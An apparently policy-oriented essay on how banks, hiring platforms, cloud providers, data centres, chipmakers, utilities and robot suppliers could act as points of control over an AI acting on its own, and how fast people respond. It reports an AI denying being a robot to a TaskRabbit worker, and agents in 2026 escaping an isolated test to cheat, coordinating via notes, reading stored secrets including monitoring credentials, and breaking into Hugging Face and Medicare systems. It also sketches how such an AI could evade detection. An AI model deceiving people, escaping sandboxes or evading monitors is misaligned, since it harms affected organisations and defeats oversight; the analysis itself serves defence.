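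These credentials would make it harder to pretend to be many people at once, though people could still lend or sell theirs to an AI. If a hiring platform allowed one account per credential, an AI that wanted 1,000 accounts would have to borrow, buy or steal credentials from 1,000 people. Anyone who helped could also report it.

Personhood credentials protect privacy by preventing accounts from being linked, but in the example of the ten bank accounts, detection improved greatly when banks could link them. The credentials would therefore be better for keeping AIs out of a service than for tracking one that had got in. Banks could keep asking for full identities, while discussion sites and small online services used the more private credentials.

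### Hiring platforms

An AI might use a hiring platform to earn money or to find workers, and the checks for each are quite different. An American employer has to verify a new employee's identity and right to work, but nobody has to prove to the employee that the employer is human. Platforms have some information about the people who post jobs, including how they pay, and could require the person posting a job to take responsibility for any AI that does the hiring.

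Workers often have little evidence to tell them whether a client is an AI. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4, assisted by a researcher, asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a puzzle meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 denied it and made up a human reason for needing help, and the worker completed the task. A verified label saying that an AI had posted the job would have let the worker make an informed choice.

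Checks on remote workers also fail quite often. In 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get jobs at 309 American companies under stolen identities. The scheme brought in about $17 million, or roughly $55,000 per company. An AI that did such work well enough could cover its running costs, at the prices in Bottleneck, with one job. But the North Koreans depended on Chapman to keep the companies' laptops, and investigators could search her home and arrest her.

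Hiring platforms are weaker chokepoints than banks because they are easier to replace. Someone who can't recruit on one site can use another, advertise locally or go through an agency. Splitting a large project into small tasks is also normal, so a platform may notice nothing unusual, and each worker may know little about the whole project. Andon's clerks knew they worked for an AI and could walk around the entire shop, but a driver who delivered one box there wouldn't have known what it was for or who had ordered it.

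## Cloud computing and data centres as points of control

An AI that lost its bank account or its hired workers could carry on for a while with what it already had, but it would stop as soon as its computers did. A saved copy might survive on a disk, but it couldn't do anything until a person or another running copy loaded it onto working chips. Computing is therefore the input an AI could least do without, and whoever runs its computers has more immediate power over it than a bank or a hiring platform does.

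Who could watch or stop a capable AI depends on where it runs. If it were running outside its developer's control, it would probably have to rent servers from a cloud company, which could check its customer and close the account. An AI running in its developer's own data centre wouldn't need to rent servers, so no cloud company would check it.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company can learn a lot about its customers without reading their files. It knows the name on each account and where the payments come from. To bill accurately, it has to record how many chips a customer uses, of which type and for how long. It can also measure how much electricity the servers draw and how much data goes in and out. Some customers encrypt their work so that even the cloud company can't read it, but that doesn't hide any of these records.

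The pattern of chip use gives some idea of what the chips are running. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and the load usually rises and falls with the number of people using it. An AI working for itself might keep its servers equally busy day and night, but plenty of businesses now leave agents running overnight, so a steady load would be weak evidence of such an AI.

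False alarms are a problem because nearly all customers are innocent. Imagine that 10 of a cloud company's 100,000 customers are AIs acting on their own, and that a test of usage patterns catches nine of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The company would have a list of about 1,000 innocent customers and nine AIs. It couldn't reasonably close all those accounts, but it could ask everyone on the list for better proof of who they are, which is much easier than asking all 100,000 customers.

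### How many servers one copy needs

Large models are easier to notice because they need a lot of memory. A model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, and to run at a useful speed it needs all of them in the chips' own memory. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and a server with eight chips that have 80 GB of memory each:

1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

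8 chips × 80 GB = 640 GB

One copy therefore fills two servers, with 280 GB left for whatever it is working on. If each chip cost $2.50 an hour to rent, the pair would cost about $29,000 a month, which is an ordinary bill for a software company. Ten thousand copies would need 20,000 servers and cost $288 million a month. Very few customers spend that much on computing, and a cloud company would know them personally.

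Smaller or compressed models weaken this advantage. Engineers can often store each parameter in half a byte with a modest loss of quality, and can train a small model to imitate a large one.

| Parameters | Bytes for each | Memory needed | Hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1 | 10,000 GB | 16 servers |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 2 servers |
| 1 trillion | ½ | 500 GB | 1 server |
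| 100 billion | ½ | 50 GB | 1 chip |
| 20 billion | ½ | 10 GB | A good gaming computer |

Better hardware has a similar effect. A server with eight newer chips of 288 GB each has 2,304 GB of memory, enough for two uncompressed copies of the trillion-parameter model. A single copy can also work on many tasks at once, so counting servers underestimates how much an AI could get done. The most capable models may continue to need many servers, but the size of model needed for any given job has tended to fall.

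### AIs that rent their own servers

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examined whether future AI agents outside anyone's control could earn money, obtain computing power, multiply and avoid being shut down. It concluded that there was no decisive barrier to this under the conditions of 2024, when some smaller providers rented out powerful servers while requiring very little proof of identity.

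The main objection was that computing is easier to control than crime. An AI might steal money in ways that are hard to prevent, but it would then have to spend it on expensive, specialised equipment from companies that governments can regulate. The more copies it ran, the easier it would be to notice.

Defenders of METR's conclusion replied that large numbers of chips were already scattered around the world, and that a few countries with lax rules could undo everyone else's efforts. But they accepted that governments could probably keep such AIs away from most chips, and that the AIs would then struggle to compete with companies that had far more. The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, because one was asking whether governments could stop every copy and the other whether they could keep the numbers small.

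Keeping the number of AI copies small would greatly reduce the threat. Karnofsky's scenario of AIs overwhelming people by force of numbers involves hundreds of millions of copies, which nobody could hide on rented servers. A few dozen copies might still survive for years and become more dangerous as computing got cheaper.

Official tests show that AI systems are getting better at the separate steps of self-replication, in which an AI copies itself onto other computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores on 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and staying in place afterwards.

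An AI would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing, so a score of 60% doesn't mean a 60% chance of success in the real world. If it had a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). With a 90% chance at each step, that rises to about 66%. Modest improvements in each step could therefore make a large difference overall, and the models in these tests are more than a year old.

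When the UK AI Security Institute published those scores, it had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to. That is less reassuring since the institute disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. The agents didn't copy themselves, but the incident shows that an agent can go well beyond its instructions in the outside world.

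Customer checks also matter more if capable models are easy to obtain. An AI company can try to keep its best model on its own machines, but anyone can download a model whose parameters are public. The UK AI Security Institute found that the leading such models performed about as well on cyber tasks as private models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone with enough servers could run one as an independent agent, deliberately or through carelessness, so the supply of servers may be the only thing left to control.

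### Inside the developer's own data centre

Staff at a developer's data centre expect AI jobs to be running at all hours, so they might not notice an AI using some of the computing power for its own purposes.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments very hard to remove, though METR expected doing so to become easier within months. METR had access to the companies' best internal models and to information that isn't public. Participation was voluntary, and any of the four companies could have quietly withdrawn. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how it designed the exercise and some of its judgements.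 An inspector with a legal right to enter would depend less on the companies' cooperation.

Measuring a data centre's total use wouldn't reveal a small deployment. If a developer has 50,000 servers and about 1% are idle or broken at any moment, that is around 500 servers, and the number changes constantly. Twenty servers running unapproved work would be too few to stand out from the normal variation.

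The developer would need to record every job and who approved it, then compare this record with what the chips were doing. If it had approved work for 49,480 servers but 49,500 were busy, someone should find out what the other 20 were doing. The AI agents must not be able to alter either the record or the count of busy servers, which is difficult to guarantee when agents also help maintain the company's software. Some developers rent their data centres from a cloud company, which could count the busy servers independently. This independent check would need both companies, because the cloud company doesn't know which jobs the developer approved.

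Once engineers have found an unauthorised job, they can stop it in seconds. The decision is harder when they suspect something is wrong but can't find it. They could shut down the whole data centre, but that would interrupt the company's products and might lose it customers. The committee in *AI 2027* faces a similar choice and votes to carry on.

Outsiders have few ways to influence that decision. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could alert officials to a problem, but only if the developer notices it and describes it honestly.

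### Identifying cloud customers

The obvious measure against AIs that rent cloud computing outside their developers' control is to make cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not made the rule final by mid-2025. The proposal was aimed at foreign hackers and would have missed an AI that posed as an American business.

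A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Congress has been more concerned with Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but don't clearly cover renting them through the cloud. According to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat cloud services as exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate this access, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion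 bill the previous month, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025).

The law firm Freshfields points out that the bill doesn't specify which countries or chips need controls, so nothing would change until the Commerce Department wrote the rules. IAPS also thinks the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. And the bill covers access by foreign persons, which doesn't obviously include an AI acting through an American company. Its main benefit here might be indirect, because cloud companies would have to check customers to tell which are foreign, and could use the same checks to find customers who don't exist.

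The EU's AI Act puts its duties on businesses that develop, sell or use AI, and doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers. But under EU rules that began to apply in August 2026, investigators in a criminal case can order a cloud company in another member state to hand over data it has kept. The company has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

China has stricter identity rules. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires real names for services such as internet access and domain registration, and Chinese cloud companies generally ask customers to verify their identity. A person willing to act as a front for an AI could still pass these checks, as with bank accounts.

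### Reporting large workloads

Governments could also require reports on very large uses of computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and required owners of the largest computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU still requires developers to report large training runs. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations in training, or if it becomes clear that it will. The Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to fine these developers from August 2026. The EU also collects yearly energy data from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, so officials should know where the large ones are. China's 2023 rules on generative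 AI require companies to register public services that could influence opinion, but set no computing threshold.

Thresholds for training would do little to reveal an AI that somebody had already trained. The two servers in the memory example have 16 chips between them. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time needed to reach the EU threshold would be:

10²⁵ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds

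or about 50 years. But 10,000 copies would together use that much in less than two days. A rule that counted all of a customer's computing over a month, whether for training or for running models, would therefore catch a large population of AIs and still leave small businesses alone. A customer could spread its work over several accounts or companies, so regulators would also need to add up accounts that had the same owner.

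### Checking where the chips are

Oversight of data centres works only if governments know where the data centres are. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer at a known place can send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. With several such computers, an official could usually work out which country the chip was in.

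The US Chip Security Act would require checks like this for exported chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft also allows facility inspections or statements from the companies. A company's statement would be much weaker evidence than a signal from the chip.

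The chip industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. Foster's account is plausible because in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

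Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirements. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but both points are clear from the text. The bill applies only to chips in foreign countries, so it would reveal nothing about a data centre in Virginia.

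In November Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to its annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed stronger chip restrictions. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills. The measures weren't yet law, but they had a good chance because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

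The EU's AI Act has no such requirement. China has treated tracking as a threat. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, including location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. It may therefore be hard to turn a system designed to catch smugglers into one that rival governments trust. Even if they trusted it, they couldn't tell from a chip's location what the chip was doing.

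### Which measures are ready

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the abilities governments would need to stop dangerous AI work. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. It distinguishes between restrictions on training new models, on further training of existing ones, and on inference, which means running a finished model. Limits on inference matter most for an AI that is already acting on its own.

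They also grade how ready each measure is. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that it would take significant effort, and "low" that not even a working prototype exists or important details are undecided. These are their grades for measures that affect data centres and cloud companies:

| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| High | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, monitoring them continuously, controlling or shutting off a data centre's chips |
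| Medium | Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres, deciding which data centres need oversight, making chips that can run models but not train them |
| Low | Building location checks or usage limits into chips, monitoring work through software, controlling home computers |

The grades suggest that governments could begin with methods that need no new technology, such as having inspectors count chips and compare the number with shipping records. Barnett and colleagues call their grades preliminary, and the one for location checks may already be too pessimistic if Foster is right about Nvidia. A high grade also doesn't mean that a country would let the inspectors in.

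Not all of these measures would help against an AI that already exists. Chips that can only run models would stop it from training a successor, but it could keep running on them indefinitely. A capable AI might also be able to interfere with monitoring software. Controls on home computers are among the least developed of these measures, but they would matter mainly if useful models became small enough to run on such machines.

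Barnett and colleagues recommend that countries start tracking chips soon, since this will be harder later. That seems right, because inspectors will know what to look for if a country records each chip when the manufacturer ships it, and finding several million chips after years of resale would be a much bigger job. They also think shutting down an AI would be fairly straightforward if it ran only in data centres, but perhaps impossible if it had spread to many personal computers, in which case governments might have to consider emergency measures such as cutting power.

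### Computing as a chokepoint

The six tests for a chokepoint give quite different results for rented servers and for the developer's own:

| Test | Rented from a cloud company | In the developer's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| How few suppliers? | Four companies have over 70% of the market, but many smaller ones share the rest | One |
| How hard to replace? | Chips are essential, but the AI can change companies | Hard, unless the AI can copy itself elsewhere |
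| How visible? | Obvious at thousands of servers, easy to miss at one or two | Only to the developer, if it tracks every job |
| How fast is a cutoff? | Minutes | Seconds once engineers find the job |
| How much harm to others? | Little, if the company closes one account | A lot, if engineers have to stop everything |
| How long would the AI need it? | Until it controls data centres of its own | Until it can run elsewhere |

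Computing's greatest strength as a chokepoint is speed, because a cloud company can switch off the computers an AI is already using, while chip bans and frozen bank accounts can't. But a company that acts alone could lose most of this advantage. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy a trillion-parameter model that takes up 1,000 GB to another provider in about 13 minutes, so the AI may already be running elsewhere by the time the first company closes its account.

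Cloud companies could share warnings, as banks do, and close linked accounts at the same time. They would need legal protection to exchange information about customers, and innocent customers would need a way to appeal. An agreement among the four largest companies could quickly cover most of the market. The remaining companies are a bigger problem, because an AI refused by all four would look for the provider with the weakest checks. A government could make the large companies' chip suppliers or network partners require the remaining companies to meet the same standard, but this would not work on a provider that already owned its chips and was based in an uncooperative country.

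Cloud companies would lose their leverage over the AI if it, or a company acting for it, bought its own servers. The AI would then depend on whoever supplied the building, electricity, repairs and replacement chips.

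## Chip plants, power supply and robot makers as points of control

An AI that owned its servers would still have to replace them as they failed, and it would need more of them to run more copies of itself. To do this without people, it would need chip plants, power stations and robots under its own control. These take years to build and are hard to hide, so people would have a good chance of noticing. But refusing to supply new machines would do little to stop the ones the AI already had.

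### From design to finished chip

An AI chip starts as a design on a computer. Nvidia dominates chip design, but this step is probably the easiest for an AI to take over because it doesn't need a factory.

Nvidia has no chip plants. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips, using lithography machines that project patterns of light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025 and has about 83% of the whole lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It buys the mirrors for its EUV machines from a single supplier, the German company Zeiss.

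TSMC had 75% of the contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung had 6.4%, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5%. These figures include simple chips for cars and appliances, so they probably understate TSMC's lead in advanced chips.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix 50% of this market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so one government has authority over the suppliers of more than four-fifths of the market.

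Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor and memory with thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two processors with eight stacks of memory. TSMC does most of this packaging too, and IDC (2026) reports that the company has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month.

Existing plants could go on making chips if ASML stopped selling machines, but if TSMC stopped work, the supply of new chips would run out within months. ASML may have a faster option than halting sales, since Bloomberg reported in 2024 that it could remotely disable its machines at TSMC.

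A ban on new chips would hurt an AI mainly by letting others overtake it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. At IBM's failure rates, an AI that could not replace failed hardware would still have 54–78% of its hardware after a year. A competitor that kept growing at the industry's pace would have about 2.5 times its original capacity by then, so it would have grown three- to fivefold relative to the AI. That would help people only if they controlled the competitor.

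### What export controls delayed

The United States has been using this supply chain against China since 2018, when it began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would otherwise have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. In October 2022 the United States also restricted sales of AI chips and a wider range of chipmaking tools.

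SMIC still has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print fine circuits in several passes. Its best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, and that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would then be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

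The controls can't explain the whole gap, because Samsung is free to buy EUV machines and still has less than a tenth of TSMC's market share. The tacit knowledge Lee describes may be part of the reason.

The controls also had much less effect on Chinese AI models than on Chinese chips. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed the models' improvement, though a shortage of chips may have limited how many people could use them. DeepSeek, for example, had to restrict access to its service after releasing a popular model. A chip shortage might similarly limit how many copies of an AI could run, but not make each copy much less capable.

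### What leaked

Chips have been far harder to control than the machines that make them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and how many each sold. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000. Because they rely on some of the same cases, their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

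Trade records provide some separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Huawei also obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through a shell company, and Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before a ban took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Roughly a third of the 1.5 million chips it expects Huawei to make this year will contain stockpiled or smuggled memory. The ban therefore took up to two years to have its full effect, which supports Fishman's advice against tightening restrictions step by step.

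Chipmaking tools are easier to control than chips, mostly because they are larger and fewer. ASML ships about one EUV machine a week, to a handful of customers. Each costs more than $100 million, and one at an Intel plant in Oregon weighs 165 tons. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million AI chips this year, and a traveller could carry several in a suitcase. An AI using a false name might well obtain some chips, but it would have very little chance of getting an EUV machine.

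### How far China found substitutes

Chinese companies have replaced foreign memory much faster than foreign lithography. The memory maker CXMT increased its share of the world market for ordinary memory from 4% to 10% in a year. It is also expanding its production of high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei used only Chinese supplies, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

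In July, China began making its own version of the better DUV machines, which use immersion, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). The target is five a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). China also has a prototype EUV machine, which hasn't produced any chips.

In October the startup Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, while ASML's machines use several hundred. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company is three to five years from mass production. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine, and experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable one within ten years.

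The controls probably sped up this work, but they didn't start it. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2018.

China has also weakened American leverage by declining to buy American chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, partly because it feared that Huawei was catching up, though McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei was falling further behind. But in July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was approving imports case by case and favouring its own chips (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November Nvidia stopped the shipments without explaining why (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*,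 2026).

An AI would have less reason to refuse foreign chips. It could buy as many as it could afford while it worked on making its own.

China has had to try to copy ASML's machines because it can't buy them, but an AI that controlled an American or Taiwanese company could order one. Export controls wouldn't apply if the machine stayed in a permitted country. ASML is almost fully booked for 2027, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, so a new customer would probably have to wait at least a year, which would give people time to ask what the machine was for.

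### Electricity and land

Electricity use can reveal a large population of AIs but not a small one. At 10 kilowatts each, the 20,000 servers that held 10,000 copies in the earlier example would draw 200 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 170,000 American homes, and a utility would certainly notice. A single copy on two servers would use as much power as 17 homes, which is normal for a business.

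Large sites are also hard to hide from other countries. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A new data centre usually needs planning permission and a grid connection, and often a water supply, so several organisations can delay or refuse it. New power stations also have to wait for a grid connection. A typical American power project completed in 2023 had applied for one nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

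A rich company can avoid some of these delays. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got its first data centre in Memphis running in about four months, partly by bringing in mobile gas turbines. An AI with plenty of money could do the same, but it would then depend on a gas pipeline, and three companies make most of the world's large turbines.

American voters are already using local approval to restrict data centres, for reasons unrelated to AI takeover. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

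The results probably exaggerate how unpopular data centres are, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have organised. A defeat in one county may also send the developer to another. Still, the voters didn't need to know what the computers would be doing or persuade anyone in Washington, so they could block a site even if national officials had come to rely on an AI's advice.

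A state or national government might be able to overrule local authorities, much as the special economic zones in *AI 2027* let builders avoid ordinary restrictions. Any law that exempts AI infrastructure from local approval is worth watching closely, even if the stated reason is competition with China.

Refusing a permit doesn't affect a data centre that is already running. A utility could cut off the data centre's electricity, but the operator could sue, and a site with its own turbines might not need the utility.

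### Robots and their parts

Manufacturers still sell roughly ten times as many robotic arms as humanoids. Chinese companies make most of the humanoids. The best-known makers of arms are Fanuc and Yaskawa in Japan, ABB in Switzerland and the Chinese-owned German company Kuka.

Robot parts come from fewer places than the robots themselves. Japan's Nabtesco says it supplies about 60% of the precision gears for the larger joints of industrial robots. Harmonic Drive Systems, also Japanese, is a leading maker of the smaller gears that humanoid robots often use, though Chinese competitors are growing. Many companies make motors and sensors, but the best small motors need rare-earth magnets, which mostly come from China.

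In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for some magnets. Musk said this had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, because China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. A supplier could ask a robot maker for similar assurances about AI-run factories, but it would have to trust the answers or send inspectors.

A big expansion in robot production would show up early in orders for gears. If each of the 570,000 robot arms sold in a year needs six precision gears, the industry uses about 3.4 million gears a year. If a humanoid needs 20, a million humanoids would need 20 million, nearly six times as many. An order of that size would be visible well before the robots were built, because gear makers would first have to build new factories.

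Robot orders wouldn't show who was behind an expansion in robot production, because ordinary companies that wanted cheaper labour would place the same orders. Where the robots went would be more informative. A million robots in warehouses would do little to make AIs less dependent on people, while 10,000 that could maintain chip plants and power stations might do a great deal.

### Signs that AIs could soon do without people

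In a discussion with Lee, Cotra suggests measuring the share of TSMC's physical work that machines already do, then doing the same for power generation and the rest of the supply chain. Nobody publishes these numbers regularly, but governments could collect them from a few hundred important sites.

| What to measure | What would be a warning |
|---|---|
| Hours of human work per 1,000 wafers at chip plants, including contractors and visiting engineers | They halve within a year |
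| The longest time a chip plant, mine or power station can run normally with nobody on site | It passes three months |
| The share of robot repairs that robots do themselves | It passes half |
| The share of new robots going to chip plants, mines, power stations and robot factories | It rises quickly while those sites lose staff |
| The number of essential parts and materials that still need human workers | It approaches zero |

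Nobody has tested these thresholds, and any one of them could easily mislead on its own. For example, Fanuc has long been able to run parts of its robot factories unattended for up to 30 days, but it is far from self-sufficient because people still supply the materials and fix what breaks. The last measure in the table is the strictest, because it covers every essential part and material.

A steady decline in staff would give people years of warning. A chip plant with 2,000 workers that halved their number every year would still have about 60 after five years and two after ten. A sudden advance in general-purpose robots could make the decline much faster, so tests of whether plants can run unattended would be especially useful. A government could require a plant to send its staff home for a week each year and report how much output fell. Owners would object to the cost, though they might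 also find the results useful.

Unusual stockpiles could be another sign. Chinese firms bought far more memory than they needed at the time because they expected to lose access to it, and an AI expecting to lose its suppliers might do the same. A data centre with 10,000 servers would need at most about 6,000 replacements a year at IBM's failure rates. If its operator ordered 20,000 without planning to expand, the manufacturer should ask why.

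### The six tests

| Test | Chipmaking tools | AI chips | Electricity and land | Robots and parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How few suppliers? | One for EUV | One main designer and one main manufacturer | Often one utility per site, but thousands of possible sites | Few for gears and magnets, many for other parts |
| How hard to replace? | Very hard | Hard to make, easier to smuggle | Possible by moving or generating power on site | Getting easier |
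| How visible? | Nearly every sale | Large orders | Large sites | Large orders, but not their purpose |
| How fast is a cutoff? | Years, unless ASML disables machines | Years | Hours or days for power, but permits affect only new sites | Months or years, as parts wear out |
| How much harm to others? | Severe if it stops all sales | Severe if it stops all sales | Little for one site, a lot for a region | Severe for factories that use robots |
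| How long would an AI need it? | Until it can make its own tools or use simpler ones | Until it can make its own chips | Until it controls enough generation | Until its robots can make more robots |

EUV machines are the strongest of these chokepoints against an AI trying to build its own industry. They would be less useful against one willing to use older chips, since SMIC has shown that DUV machines can make fairly advanced chips. Such an AI would need more chips and electricity for the same work, which would make its data centres larger and easier to find.

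How much cutting off supplies would harm other people depends mostly on whether suppliers can identify the AI's orders. If ASML refused one suspicious customer, it could sell the chipmaking machine to the next company in the queue. But governments would have to stop every sale if nobody knew which customer was working for the AI, and the makers of phones, cars and medical equipment would soon run short of chips.

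## Whether people would notice and act in time

Suppliers can refuse to serve an AI only if somebody notices a problem, has the authority to act and accepts the consequences. In 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations, and the records show how slowly people can respond. These were fairly easy cases, because the agents weren't trying to take over anything and their developer had detailed logs of what they did.

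### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on computers it meant to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had got stuck on very hard problems and were mainly trying to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere.

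People at OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of both around then, but the leaders responsible for security incidents didn't realize how important they were. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to a test and found agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents crashed the service by overloading it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

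Between 11 and 13 July, the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, said staff hadn't realised that the models had broken out again until Hugging Face's announcement.

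The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the agents first reached the internet, and it didn't stop them immediately. OpenAI's technical report shows that agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets less than three hours after the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Medicare and the other cases

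OpenAI took much longer to notice that an agent had entered Australian government systems in June.

| Incident | When it began | When OpenAI noticed | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to a German wiki | Mid-May | Some weeks before September | Outside researchers published the evidence in September |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September |
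| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an intrusion |

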